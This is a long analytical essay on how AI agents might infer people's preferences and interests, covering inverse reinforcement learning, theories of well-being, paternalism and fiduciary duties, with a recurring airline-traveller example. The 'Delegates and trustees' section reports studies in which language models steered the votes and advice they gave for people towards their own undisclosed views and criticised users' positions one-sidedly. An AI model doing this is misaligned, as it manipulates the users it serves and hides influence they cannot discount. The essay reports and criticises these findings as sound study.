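Inverse reinforcement learning does not produce a unique answer. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) call this problem *degeneracy*. Many reward functions would make any given behaviour optimal, including one that gives zero reward for everything, like the constant utility function in Afriat's setting. To choose among the rest, Ng and Russell suggested rules of thumb, such as picking the function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the largest margin.

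Some of the spare reward functions are hard to spot. For example, a function that fits the traveller's trips could be altered to add 50 points whenever she boards a flight to Sydney and subtract 50 whenever she leaves Sydney. If every such flight reaches Sydney and she always travels on, the changes cancel out and the altered function predicts the same trips. But if fog diverts half the flights to Brisbane, the altered function still adds 50 points for each boarding and subtracts them only half the time. An agent using it would start steering her towards flights that are likely to be diverted.

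*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states that, generally, behaviour alone determines the reward function only up to adjustments that cancel out in this way. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that behaviour also doesn't determine the rewards for situations that never arise. The agent therefore can't infer from ordinary bookings what the traveller would want in an evacuation, unless it assumes that the same few weights still apply. Gabriel makes a similar point about emergencies, which people rarely face but which may matter a great deal morally.

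Observing someone under different conditions removes some of this ambiguity. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that two sufficiently different environments can be enough to determine the reward function of people who follow the noisy-choice rule. According to Rawat and Rust, the remaining uncertainty is a constant added to every reward, which is harmless. In the Sydney example, observing trips in both clear weather and fog would expose the false 50 points.

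Economists more often fix the reward of one action in advance. In a 2026 study of people reading serialised fiction, described by Rawat and Rust, the researchers set the reward for giving up on a story at zero and measured all other rewards against it. If an assumption like this is wrong, the model can still fit the behaviour perfectly while getting the rewards wrong. But some forecasts about changed circumstances don't depend on the assumption, because they are the same for all the reward functions that fit.

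Ambiguity also does less harm when an agent stays in the setting it learned from. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that under the noisy-choice rule, behaviour nearly determines the reward function as long as nobody uses it in a new environment. This may partly explain why the method suits route planning, where roads change little from day to day.

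### Separating goals from errors

All these results assume that the observer knows roughly how people turn goals into actions. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what happens without that assumption. They describe a person as a reward function and a *planner*, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's skill, bias and confusion. The observer has to infer both the reward function and the planner from behaviour alone.

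The observer can't do this, even with perfect knowledge of how the person would act in every situation. For any behaviour and any reward function, there is some planner that would produce that behaviour from that reward function. Three readings are especially easy to construct, and the table applies them to the traveller's habit of booking the cheap ticket with the nineteen-hour wait.

| Reading | Her goal | How she chooses | What would help her |
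|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | To book exactly these tickets | She does whatever serves her goal best | More of the same |
| Anti-rational | To avoid exactly these tickets | She does whatever serves her goal worst | The opposite |
| Indifferent | None | She would book these tickets whatever her goal was | Nothing in particular |

All three readings predict her next booking equally well, so observing more bookings can't show which one is right. Observing her in more environments helps with ordinary degeneracy, but it can't separate these readings either. Yet the right way to help her is completely different under each one.

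Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation, can't tell us which of these explanations is right. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any pair of goal and planner has to reproduce the person's behaviour, so it can't be much simpler than a description of that behaviour. The three readings in the table come very close to this minimum, because each consists of the behaviour plus a line or two of code.

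A realistic account of a person contains much more, because it has to say how strong each of that person's biases is. For example, experimenters have found that thinking about the last digits of their social security number changes how much people will pay for goods, and that the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. A preference for simplicity therefore favours the three empty readings over the realistic account. It also barely distinguishes the realistic account from its mirror image, which combines the opposite goal with a planner that pursues the opposite of any goal, and needs only a couple of extra minus signs.

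Armstrong and Mindermann proved that the empty readings are close to the minimum complexity and that the mirror image is about as simple as the original, provided the programming language can briefly express steps like reversing a sign. They only conjecture that the realistic account is more complex. In support, they point out that judgements of what is rational vary between cultures, and even within one person depending on the order of the questions, so a realistic account has to include choices that the behaviour doesn't settle.

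Armstrong and Mindermann accept that nobody seriously believes the anti-rational reading, and that people often agree when they attribute goals and mistakes to each other. But the theorem applies to human observers too, so they argue that people must share assumptions that did not come from observation alone. They call these *normative assumptions* because they concern what counts as a reasonable goal or a sensible way of pursuing it. An AI system would need to have them built in.

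If the agent asks the traveller what she wants, her answer is one more piece of behaviour to interpret. The agent can learn from it by assuming that people usually try to tell the truth about themselves, but that is also an assumption about how goals lead to actions.

### Assumptions about how people err

The right assumption about a person's beliefs can make a puzzling choice informative. Kőszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Revealed mistakes and revealed preferences*, imagine someone who has just seen a coin land heads six times in a row. He chooses a bet that gives him blueberries if the next flip is tails and huckleberries if it is heads. After six tails, he chooses the reverse. If he commits the gambler's fallacy, he expects the streak to end and has chosen to get blueberries when it does, so he must like them more. If he just enjoys betting on changes, we can't infer from his choices which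 berry he prefers.

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) built a program that infers people's preferences while allowing for two human failings, false beliefs and *hyperbolic discounting*. In hyperbolic discounting, a reward becomes much more attractive as it gets close. Someone may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30, yet when the thirtieth day arrives, take the $100 rather than wait one more day for the $110.

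Their examples take place on a small map with a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut store. Alice prefers the cafe and takes the shortest route to it, but the route passes a donut store and she gives in to a temptation she hadn't foreseen. Beth has similar preferences but foresees the temptation, so she takes a longer route to avoid the store. The program considers many combinations of preferences, beliefs, discounting and randomness, and uses Bayesian updating to work out which best explain a route.

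The program can infer preferences that counting choices would miss. In one case, a person ate donuts on two of three occasions and took the long way round to the cafe on the other. The program gave a 59 per cent probability that this person preferred the cafe. A version without hyperbolic discounting inferred that the person preferred donuts and had to treat the detour as random.

Evans and colleagues then compared the program with human judges. In their first experiment, 120 people saw Alice's or Beth's route and were told that she had accurate information and had previously shown a preference for the cafe. They gave the highest ratings to explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it. In the second, 71 people wrote their own explanations without that background. False beliefs and plain preferences were more common explanations than temptation. Some people thought the walker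 on Beth's route had been heading for the noodle shop and found it closed. The program's three most likely kinds of explanation matched theirs. In the third, 50 people judged the person who ate donuts twice, and 54 per cent thought the cafe was that person's real favourite.

That last figure has a margin of error of 7 points, so it is hard to distinguish from an even split. Still, it shows that many people don't equate the most frequent choice with the preferred one. But the experiments measure only how well the program agrees with human judges, since nobody knows what an imaginary diner really wants. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, the program's normative assumptions come from people. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the field needs other standards.

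Borrowed assumptions also have to be accurate. Suppose the traveller chose the $900 ticket, with its nineteen-hour wait, three months before departure. If future discomfort counts fully for her, avoiding an hour's wait is worth less than about $9 to her. If discomfort three months away counts only half as much, the limit rises to about $19. Skalse and Abate proved that, in the worst case, even a tiny error in the assumed discount rate, or in the assumed consequences of the person's actions, can make the inferred reward function almost unrelated to the true one.

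Typical errors may be much smaller than the worst case, and the noisy-choice rule tolerates several other kinds of mistake. Skalse and Abate also mention earlier experiments in which more accurate models of human behaviour led to smaller errors. They conclude that engineers should use the method cautiously, check the reward functions it produces and combine it with other sources of information.

### How long people take to choose

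Other evidence about a decision, such as how long it took, can supply some of the information missing from the choice itself. People tend to decide faster when they care more about the difference between the options. Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025), in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, apply this to a standard model from psychology, in which evidence for two options accumulates until it reaches a threshold. Evidence accumulates faster when the person's preference is stronger, and the threshold is higher when the person is more cautious. If the observer ignores the timing, the model reduces to the noisy-choice rule.

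In the simplest version of the model, the frequencies of the two choices determine the pull multiplied by the caution, and the timing helps to determine the pull divided by the caution, so an observer with both kinds of data can work out the pull and the caution separately. In the 80 per cent example, if two travellers choose the shorter wait equally often but one takes four times as long to decide, the slower one feels half the pull and is twice as cautious.

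Echenique and colleagues tested their method on an experiment in which people chose between smaller payments sooner and larger payments later. For each participant, they fitted the model to 100 choices and predicted another 40, with an average error of 6 per cent. Adding response times improved the predictions and made people look more patient than their choices alone suggested. This difference matters because the inferred rewards can be sensitive to discounting.

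*Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) reports that earlier systems needed substantially less data to learn preferences when they used response times as well as choices. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), response times also let an observer make weaker assumptions about the randomness in people's choices. But the psychological model still assumes that people are pulled towards the option they like better. Someone reliably drawn to the option they like less would make the same choices at the same speeds as someone who prefers that option, so response times can't rule out the anti-rational reading.

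### Choices also depend on beliefs

A traveller drives on the left in Melbourne and on the right in Washington because she expects other drivers to do the same, not because her preferences have changed. An observer who ignored her expectations would infer two opposite preferences.

*Revealed preference, belief, and game theory* (Hausman 2000) argues that the notion of revealed preference is unclear and that economists should abandon it. In Hausman's view, its defenders confused the reasonable demand that economic theories be testable with a demand to avoid all mention of mental states. The mistake is especially clear in game theory, because each player's choice depends on what they expect the others to do. Gabriel cites Amartya Sen for the related worry that nobody can infer preferences from behaviour without controversial assumptions about human rationality.

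Behaviour alone provides too little information to identify both preferences and beliefs. In a problem with ten possible situations and three possible actions in each, a complete record of behaviour supplies twenty independent numbers, the probabilities of the actions. By Rawat and Rust's count, the preferences and beliefs that might lie behind it involve about 300. Economists usually reduce the number of unknowns by assuming that people's beliefs match the real probabilities. They can also assume the preferences and infer the beliefs. One study assumed that professional tennis players want only to win the game, and used their serves to estimate what they believed about their chances. An observer who does not know what people want or what they believe cannot use either method.

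Defenders of revealed preference theory reply that it needs only a little psychology. *In defence of revealed preference theory* (Thoma, 2020) argues that the objection from belief shows only that the theory must accept a "limited mentalism" about the options a person chooses between. The observer has to describe the options as the person sees them, but can still treat preferences as patterns in choice. On this view, the traveller always picks "the side that other drivers use", so her preference is the same in both cities.

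Another objection to revealed preference theory is that it explains nothing. If preferring tea just means choosing it, then saying that someone prefers tea doesn't explain why they chose it. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, replies that this objection relies on the wrong idea of explanation. On the unificationist view, a theory can explain by bringing many different facts under a few patterns, even if it doesn't identify their causes. Beck (2024), in *The specter of revealed preference theory*, examines three strategies for defending the theory and rejects all of them.

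Thoma's reply may be enough for economics, but to describe the options as the traveller sees them, an AI agent has to know what she believes about connections, delays and visas, and her bookings don't contain that information. The agent also has to know which options she had. If the short connection was sold out, it can't infer anything about her patience from her nineteen-hour wait. Skalse and Abate mention earlier work which found that mistakes about the available options can sometimes be catastrophic for this kind of inference.

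Treating preferences as mere patterns in choice removes Armstrong and Mindermann's puzzle, because there is then no hidden goal for the observer to get wrong. But it is also less clear why anyone should want an AI system to satisfy such preferences.

### Whether revealed preferences deserve authority

Gabriel grants that revealed preferences have practical advantages as a target, since the data are available and economists have studied the approach thoroughly. But he thinks satisfying them is at best a weak proxy for happiness or autonomy, and he raises three problems that would remain even if a system could identify these preferences perfectly.

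People can prefer things that harm them. They may not know about the harm, or they may be addicted, discount the future severely or want to hurt themselves. Evans and colleagues give the example of someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A model could predict this person's behaviour very well without identifying what they value. The same worry applies to social media feeds that rank posts by what users click on.

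Better inference can partly remedy this. A program that allows for false beliefs and temptation might conclude that the smoker would rather not smoke. But an agent that acts on this conclusion is following something closer to an informed preference, instead of the preference revealed by the smoker's choices, and is relying on its designers' view of which choices count as mistakes.

People also have preferences about how others live, including their private and sexual behaviour, and some preferences are malicious. A manager might always book the most exhausting flights for an employee he dislikes. An agent that studied his bookings carefully enough would learn to find even worse ones. It would have inferred his preference correctly, so a better inference method would not fix the problem. The agent would need a standard from outside the manager's preferences to decide whether to count them.

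Gabriel's last objection is that preferences adapt to circumstances. He quotes Sen's remark that a person who has had a life of misfortune may be "more easily reconciled to deprivations" than someone raised in better conditions. Such people may want less because they have come to believe they can't hope for more. A system that learned from their choices would then treat the effects of poverty or discrimination as their preferences.

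Suppose a second traveller could for years afford only the cheapest ticket and stopped looking at the others. Her record contains dozens of nights in airport chairs. If an agent knows that she was short of money, it can allow for that when it interprets her old bookings. But if she now has the money and still books the nineteen-hour wait out of habit, her choices are free and consistent, and each new booking makes the agent surer that she doesn't mind. To suspect otherwise, it would need information that isn't in her bookings, such as how a night without sleep affects most people.

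## Interests deduced from knowledge about people

Suppose the second traveller loses a night's sleep every month because she habitually books the nineteen-hour wait, and this is slowly raising her blood pressure. She has felt no ill effects and is content. An agent that draws on medical research could conclude that the habit is bad for her, but that conclusion depends on what makes something good or bad for a person as well as on facts about sleep.

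### Three theories of well-being

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* defines well-being as how well a person's life is going for that person. Health is usually part of well-being, but not all of it. Philosophers commonly sort theories of well-being into three types, following Derek Parfit's 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*, although *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* argues for a more expansive classification.

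According to hedonism, a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. Jeremy Bentham measured both by how long they last and how intense they are. On this view, the traveller's habit is bad for her only if it eventually makes her life less pleasant or shorter, for instance through a stroke at sixty. In the best-known argument against hedonism, Robert Nozick imagines an experience machine that would give you any experiences you liked for the rest of your life without your knowing that they were unreal. Many people would refuse to plug in, which suggests that they care about more than how their lives feel.

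Desire theories say that a life goes well when the person gets what they want. They became popular partly through economics, because pleasure is hard to measure but choices seemed to reveal desires. If only present desires count, the cheap ticket is good for the traveller because she wants it. But a furious teenager holding a gun to his own head may want to fire it at that moment, and he would plainly be better off putting it down. Most desire theorists therefore count desires over a person's whole life. If the traveller also wants to be hiking at seventy, her habit may frustrate a desire that matters more to her than saving $150.

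Simply adding up satisfied desires doesn't work either. Parfit imagined a free, harmless drug that gives no pleasure but makes you crave another dose every morning. An addict would satisfy a strong desire every day, yet it is hard to see why anyone should start. One answer is to give priority to desires about one's life as a whole, such as the desire not to be an addict.

Objective list theories hold that some things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. If health is on the list, the habit is already bad for the traveller, unless the money she saves brings her enough of something else on the list. Critics call such theories elitist. Some philosophers reply with a hybrid theory, in which the items on the list benefit a person only if that person also enjoys or wants them. On that theory, better health might not benefit a traveller who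 was completely indifferent to it.

An agent can often avoid choosing between these theories, because illness usually hurts and also frustrates people's plans. Gabriel thinks disagreement about well-being is fairly narrow, and that most people accept a core that includes health, security, food, shelter, education, autonomy, relationships and a sense of self-worth. The contented traveller is a hard case because the damage to her health has not yet affected her pleasure or her desires.

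### Informed preferences as a bridge

A person's wants are better evidence of their interests when the person knows what they are choosing. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) gives the example of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart without knowing that they are incompatible. Similarly, a person who has never tasted pineapple may have no desire for it but would love it. *Full-information* theories of well-being handle both cases by replacing a person's actual preferences with the ones they would have if they were informed, which includes knowing what each option would be like.

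A comment under *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a blog post about applying such theories to AI, explains how a machine might deduce a person's interests. The machine models how the person makes decisions, separates their aims from their beliefs, replaces the mistaken beliefs with its own better ones and runs the model again. If a thirsty person mistakes a glass of bleach for water, an accurate model predicts that they will drink it. With the belief corrected, the model predicts that they would choose water. But Armstrong and Mindermann proved that a machine can't separate aims from beliefs using behaviour alone.

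Philosophers disagree about why anyone should apply the filter. David Enoch compares it to putting a new battery in a watch, which makes sense because there is a correct time that doesn't depend on the watch. He argues that, likewise, correcting someone's desires makes sense only if there is an independent fact about what is good for them. Sobel replies that information makes a desire respond to the option as it really is. Someone testing which ice cream you like best will have you cleanse your palate between flavours, and can do so without any idea which flavour you should prefer.

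If Enoch is right, a person's fully informed preference is only evidence about their interests, and other evidence could outweigh it. If Sobel is right, that preference is what makes an option good for the person, so an AI system that disagreed with it would be wrong.

Another dispute is about desires that people would have but don't. Sobel thinks the pineapple would benefit someone who doesn't yet want it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article, a desire theory must count only desires people actually have, because otherwise there is no desire to satisfy. An agent can often avoid this dispute by giving the person the facts. If the traveller reads about blood pressure and then wants the shorter wait, both sides agree the shorter wait is good for her.

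She may read about it and still want the cheap ticket. The philosopher John Rawls imagined a brilliant mathematician who knows all her options but develops an overriding desire to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. Some philosophers accept that this is the best life for her if she really is informed and has no neurosis. Anyone who disagrees has to appeal to something besides information. Kant and others held that reason also rules out worthless goals, but Gabriel points out that there is little agreement about which goals those are.

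Full information could even create a harmful desire. The same commenter observes that an informed version of a person might want heroin if knowing all about the drug includes knowing how an addict's craving feels. A system could avoid this by using the person's current values to judge the future craving, but its designers would have to choose that rule. Sobel also mentions a common complaint about full-information theories, that nobody could know much about what such a highly idealised person would want.

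### How a system deduces an interest

To deduce a person's interest, a system needs general knowledge about people, facts about that person, a forecast for each option and a standard for ranking the outcomes. The following example uses invented numbers to show how this might work for the second traveller.

Suppose research shows that nine in ten people function badly the day after a night in an airport chair. The agent starts from this figure, although the people studied may have been older than the traveller or less used to travelling. It also knows that she has spent dozens of nights in terminals and keeps booking more. If people who function well after such nights are three times as likely to do that as people who don't, the odds that she will function badly fall from 9:1 to 3:1, a probability of 75 per cent. This step fails if the agent lacks an important fact, for example that she now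 spends the wait in an airport hotel.

The agent therefore forecasts that the cheap ticket would give her a 75 per cent chance of a bad day and put a little more strain on her heart. Ignoring the strain, the $1,050 ticket is better for her if avoiding a bad day is worth more than $200 to her, since 75 per cent of $200 is the $150 difference in fare. If the agent had used the general figure of nine in ten, the threshold would have been about $167.

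The agent still has to decide how much a bad day counts against the person's interests. A hedonist would ask how unpleasant the day is, and a desire theorist would ask how much she wants to avoid it. An objective list theorist might count the damage to her health even if she didn't feel it or mind it. The agent can check whether she slept, but it can't learn which theory to use from observations of that kind.

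The choice of standard matters more when harms lie in the distant future, because the system has to decide how much less to count them than present harms. Benthall and Shekman (2023), in *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, suggest that a system could learn what a person values and then advise them as if they were more patient than they are, though someone would have to decide how much more patient.

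Three kinds of data provide evidence of people's interests. Behaviour is a doubtful guide because people often seek an expert's help where they can't act in their own best interest. People's judgements about what they prefer are unstable, and change when a question describes the same risk as a loss instead of a gain. Surveys of well-being measure people's interests more directly, combining facts such as health and employment with how often people feel good. But they cover a person's whole life, so they are little help with a narrow matter such as flights.

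Forecasts improve when someone checks them against outcomes, and AI companies rarely do this for advice about people's lives. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, explain that developers train language models largely on raters' immediate judgements of which answer is better. Regret, or progress towards a goal, may take months to appear. By then many other things have affected the person, so it is hard to tell which advice helped. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues cite 2025 research in which people readily took personal advice from AI assistants but their well-being did not improve.

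### Delegates and trustees

Political theorists have long debated whether elected representatives should do what voters would choose (the *delegate* role) or what they themselves judge best for the voters (the *trustee* role). Edmund Burke defended the trustee role in 1774, telling the electors of Bristol that a representative who sacrifices his judgement to their opinion betrays them. *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared the two roles in language models.

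The researchers had GPT-4o write biographies of 100 imaginary Americans with varied incomes, politics and backgrounds. They chose ten policies on which experts disagree, such as raising the minimum wage, and five on which experts largely agree, such as vaccinating schoolchildren. Each policy had a second version that proposed roughly the opposite. Four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku) voted on behalf of each person.

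As a delegate, a model simply predicted the person's vote. As a trustee, it estimated how good each result would be for that person, on a scale from 0 to 100, and a formula turned the estimates into a vote. One version used six estimates, *u*₀ to *u*₅, covering successive five-year periods:

*U* = *u*₀ + α*u*₁ + α²*u*₂ + α³*u*₃ + α⁴*u*₄ + α⁵*u*₅

The number α lies between 0 and 1. Near 1, the later years count almost as much as the first five. The other version used one short-term and one long-term estimate:

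*U* = α × *u*(short) + (1 − α) × *u*(long)

Here a high α favours the short term, so it has the opposite effect. In both versions, the trustee votes yes if *U* is higher for yes than for no.

One imaginary voter, Maria, is a Republican manager who cares for her elderly parents. As her delegate, Claude predicted that she would vote against universal healthcare. As her trustee, it scored a yes vote at 55 in the short term and 70 in the long term, and a no vote at 75 in the short term and 50 in the long term. These scores produce a yes under the second formula whenever α is below one half, that is, when the long term counts for more than the short term.

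Fulay and colleagues also asked each model for its own view of every policy, without mentioning any voter. These default answers leaned liberal on the contested policies. The table shows how often the votes cast on behalf of the imaginary people matched the default answers.

| Model | Delegate | Trustee favouring the long term |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
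| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |

Support for more immigration, for example, rose from an average of 59 per cent to 92 per cent. Republican profiles changed most. Their votes on contested policies matched the model's default 19 per cent of the time under a delegate and nearly 62 per cent under a trustee, while the match rate for Democrats fell from 92 to 86 per cent. The match rate rose from 54 to 76 per cent among people earning less than $50,000, and from 73 to 78 per cent among those earning over $100,000.

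On the policies where experts agree, trustees generally moved towards the expert view. Support for restricting carbon emissions went from 75 per cent to nearly 100. Claude Sonnet's agreement with the experts rose by 17 points and Claude Haiku's by 4, but GPT-4o mini's fell.

Fulay and colleagues conclude that trustees bring votes closer to expert opinion where there is a consensus, and closer to the model's own bias where there isn't. The experiment can't fully separate these effects, because the models' default views matched the experts' on the consensus policies, with one exception. That exception was Claude Sonnet, whose default answer was no both to allowing genetically modified food and to banning it. A trustee that ignored expert opinion and voted for its default views would have scored almost perfectly on these policies.

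The rise on contested policies may not be bias either. The default view came from a prompt about whether a policy would benefit society as a whole, whereas the trustee prompts were about one person. A model may rate a universal pension as good for society and also correctly infer that it would help a poor woman in bad health. That could explain some of the change among people on low incomes, but it is less obvious why more immigration would be in the personal interest of 92 per cent of Americans.

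The reversed wordings exposed a more basic fault, which was that two models voted for opposite policies. As a trustee, Claude Haiku voted to allow genetically modified food on behalf of all 100 people, and to ban it on behalf of 86 per cent of them. GPT-4o mini did much the same, and also voted both to raise tariffs and to keep them low. Fulay and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o mini wasn't capable enough to give reliable estimates.

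The voters in the experiment were fictional, so nobody could check whether a policy benefited them. Expert agreement is a poor substitute for that check, because free trade can benefit a country and still put a particular worker out of a job.

The models are also old. *Advising or Convincing?* (Pradhan, Fore and colleagues, 2026) tests six recent ones. It measures advice instead of votes and doesn't ask the models to estimate anyone's interests, but it does show whether a model's own view still affects what it tells people. Pradhan and colleagues first made each model choose a side on 220 contested questions. In fresh conversations, they then posed as a user who leaned one way or the other and asked for help. The advice could change with the user's opinion, which would show the user's influence, or favour the model's side either way, which would show the influence of the model's own view.

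On public policy, GPT-5.6 Terra and two smaller models mostly followed the user, while Grok 4.6 argued for its own side. Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer reached no verdict in about 88 per cent of replies. All six could argue either side at full strength when asked, so Pradhan and colleagues attribute the differences to training. A trustee therefore need not favour its own view, but users may find it hard to notice when it does. When users described a dilemma as a hypothetical, the models criticised the user's position one-sidedly in 46 per cent of replies if it conflicted with the model's own, and in 16 per cent if it didn't. 85 per cent of all such critical replies did not disclose that the model had a view.

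### The paternalism objection

Even a system with no bias and perfect forecasts would face the objection that it has no business deciding what is good for people. The argument goes like this:

1. A system that acts on deduced interests will sometimes overrule a competent adult for that adult's own good.
2. Competent adults are entitled to make decisions that mainly affect themselves, including bad ones.
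3. Being right about what is good for someone does not give anyone the authority to overrule them.
4. Therefore the system wrongs the people it overrules, even when it is right about their interests.

One reply is that the first premise is false, because a system can use what it knows about people's interests to advise them and then do as they say. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (Erickson, 2026) discusses a user who asks for the best vape. A chatbot acting in the user's interests could mention the risks and still answer the question. Anderson and colleagues propose an optional mode, trained for long-term well-being, in which users choose whether the assistant carries out their requests, thinks them through with the user or challenges them. The assistant would have to justify any disagreement, and the user could overrule it.

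Anderson and colleagues compare this to a parent who refuses a child candy and to a therapist who doesn't accept everything a client says. The therapist is the better model for adults, because the client has asked for that kind of help and can leave.

Advice can still put pressure on people. *Behavior Latticing* (2026), which describes a system that infers users' motivations from their activity, warns that AI output often sounds authoritative, which hides the subjective judgements behind it. The paper suggests letting users edit the system's proposals. The undisclosed views that Pradhan and colleagues found make this worry more serious, because users can't discount opinions they don't know about.

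Others accept that people are entitled to make bad decisions, but only up to a point. Gabriel suggests that AI should not harm human interests, and treats this as a rough limit on acceptable uses. On this view, the system intervenes only when serious harm is likely, and in those cases the theories of well-being mostly agree. Erickson would consider how severe and likely the harm is, whether it is sudden or gradual, and whether it affects other people. One night in an airport falls far short of serious harm by any of these tests, so an agent should book the ticket the traveller asks for. Her monthly habit is a better reason for a warning than for a refusal.

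Someone in acute distress may also not be making a competent decision. *Adaptive Capitulation* (2026) treats vulnerability as a condition that arises in particular circumstances, not a fixed trait of certain people, so a system can't rely on sorting users into vulnerable and not vulnerable in advance. People stop using a system that is too restrictive or find ways around it, but a system that complies with every request abandons its duty of care.

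The third premise is the hardest to deny. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a theory of well-being has no direct moral implications, and that someone could hold a highly elitist theory while forbidding all paternalistic interference. An objective list can also include autonomy, so that overruling people makes them worse off in one respect. But if autonomy is only one good among several, a large enough gain in health would outweigh its loss. The second premise describes an entitlement, which is stronger than a good that can be outweighed in this way.

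### Fiduciary duties

The law imposes duties on some experts who know more than the people they serve. A *fiduciary*, such as a lawyer, doctor or investment adviser, must act for someone else with loyalty and care. One reason for these duties is that clients can't write a contract covering everything an expert might do. Benthall and Shekman note that instructions to an AI system can't cover everything it might do either.

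Lawyers interpret a fiduciary's loyalty under either an *obedience* model, in which the fiduciary follows directions, or a *best-interests* model, which allows more discretion. Benthall and Shekman favour the best-interests model for AI, and give the example of an email provider that briefly keeps deleted messages in case the user deleted them by accident. But the professional duties they list also include a doctor's duty to obtain informed consent and an investment adviser's duty to carry out instructions well, so a fiduciary's discretion is not a general power to overrule people.

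"Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence" sets out six steps for designing or auditing an AI system that must act with loyalty and care toward the people it serves. The designer establishes the system's context, identifies whom it serves, assesses those people's interests, decides how to combine the interests when they conflict, checks that the system is loyal to them, and checks that it takes appropriate care. The law sometimes makes it simpler to assess interests. Under the prudent investor rule, for instance, a trustee serves a beneficiary by investing according to modern portfolio theory, a standard method of balancing risk and return. The rule gives the trustee a clear target, but it does not require the trustee to sell shares that the beneficiary objects to on political grounds.

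*Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) concentrates on conflicts of interest. It would place the duty on the companies that develop and deploy agents, since software is not a legal person and has no money to pay damages. Those companies would have to disclose commercial relationships that could influence an agent, and prevent it from steering users towards the companies' own products or partners against the users' interests. They could use the data an agent collects only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gave informed consent to other uses. The agent would need the user's explicit approval before taking certain high-stakes actions.

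These obligations require much less knowledge of what is good for people than the best-interests model does. For example, an investigator does not need a theory of well-being to establish that an agent booked an expensive hotel because the hotel pays the agent's developer.

Under existing fiduciary law, courts judge compliance after the fact. Benthall and Shekman imagine a social media company that defends an addictive service by arguing that heavy use shows what users want. A court could reject this argument by asking what a prudent user would want, given research on addiction. But Genasci Smith and colleagues doubt that private lawsuits would be enough, because users rarely see the options an agent passed over and most would lose too little money to sue. They want companies to report harmful incidents to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. They also want a technical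 standard that would let banks and shops verify who controls an agent and what its user has authorised.

Little of this is law yet. Erickson notes that chatbots currently owe their users no fiduciary duty. The European Union imposes one on certain companies that handle people's data on their behalf. In the United States, Senator Mark Warner proposed a bill in June 2026 that would require providers of AI agents to register with the Federal Trade Commission and would forbid agents from benefiting at the user's expense. It was still a discussion draft in August.

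Even with such a law, a court could more easily find that an agent took a commission on the traveller's ticket than that it neglected her sleep. To find neglect, the court would need something like a prudent traveller rule, and a general rule might not suit someone who sleeps well in a chair.

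## What a stated preference says about preferences and about interests

If a general rule about sleep might not suit a particular traveller, the agent can ask her. An answer such as "I don't mind nights in airports" takes her a few seconds to give. But she may misreport what she prefers, and what she prefers may be bad for her. An agent that uses her answer to infer her interests has to allow for both possibilities.

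### From a statement to an interest

Suppose the agent must order the Washington traveller's meal, either a lentil salad or pasta with a dessert. The probabilities here are invented. Before asking her, the agent gives each preference a probability of 0.5. If she prefers the salad, she says so with probability 0.9. If she prefers the pasta, she still says "salad" with probability 0.4, because salad is the respectable answer. The salad is in her interest with probability 0.8 if she prefers it and 0.6 if she doesn't, perhaps because people who dislike their meal leave it and land hungry.

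Of 100 such travellers, 50 prefer the salad, and 45 of them ask for it. Of the 50 who prefer the pasta, 20 also ask for the salad. The agent therefore hears "salad" 65 times, and 45 of those 65 travellers (69 per cent) prefer it. The salad is good for 36 of the 45 and 12 of the other 20, or 48 of the 65 (74 per cent).

| What the agent knows | Chance she prefers the salad | Chance the salad is in her interest |
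|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 70% |
| She said "salad" | 69% | 74% |
| She said "pasta" | 14% | 63% |
| She certainly prefers the salad | 100% | 80% |
| She certainly prefers the pasta | 0% | 60% |

Her answer "salad" moves the agent's belief about her preference by 19 points and its belief about her interest by only 4. "Pasta" is stronger evidence of her preference, because few people who want the salad would give the less respectable answer. If she says "pasta", there is an 86 per cent chance that she prefers it.

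The last two rows show the most the agent could learn about her interest from her answer. Even if the agent could read her preference perfectly, its belief about her interest would stay between 60 and 80 per cent.

### The data-processing inequality

This limit is an instance of a general rule. In the example, her interests affect her answer only through her preferences. Once we know which meal she prefers, learning whether the salad is good for her doesn't change the probability that she says "salad". The three form a chain:

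interest → preference → statement

For any such chain, the *data-processing inequality* holds:

I(interest; statement) ≤ I(interest; preference)

Here I stands for *mutual information*, the average amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It is measured in bits, and one bit is enough to settle a yes-or-no question with even odds. In the meal example, her answer carries about 0.21 bits about her preference, her preference carries about 0.035 bits about her interest, and her answer carries about 0.009 bits about her interest. More honest answers could raise that last figure to at most 0.035, however the agent analysed them.

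How much this matters depends on how closely her preferences follow her interests. The two may differ because people can be misinformed or can adapt their preferences to constrained circumstances, both familiar reasons that Li (2026) mentions in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*. Suppose instead that she knows a lot about nutrition and her own health, so that the salad is in her interest with probability 0.95 if she prefers it and 0.2 if she doesn't. The same answer, "salad", now raises the agent's probability that the salad is in her interest from about 58 to 72 per cent.

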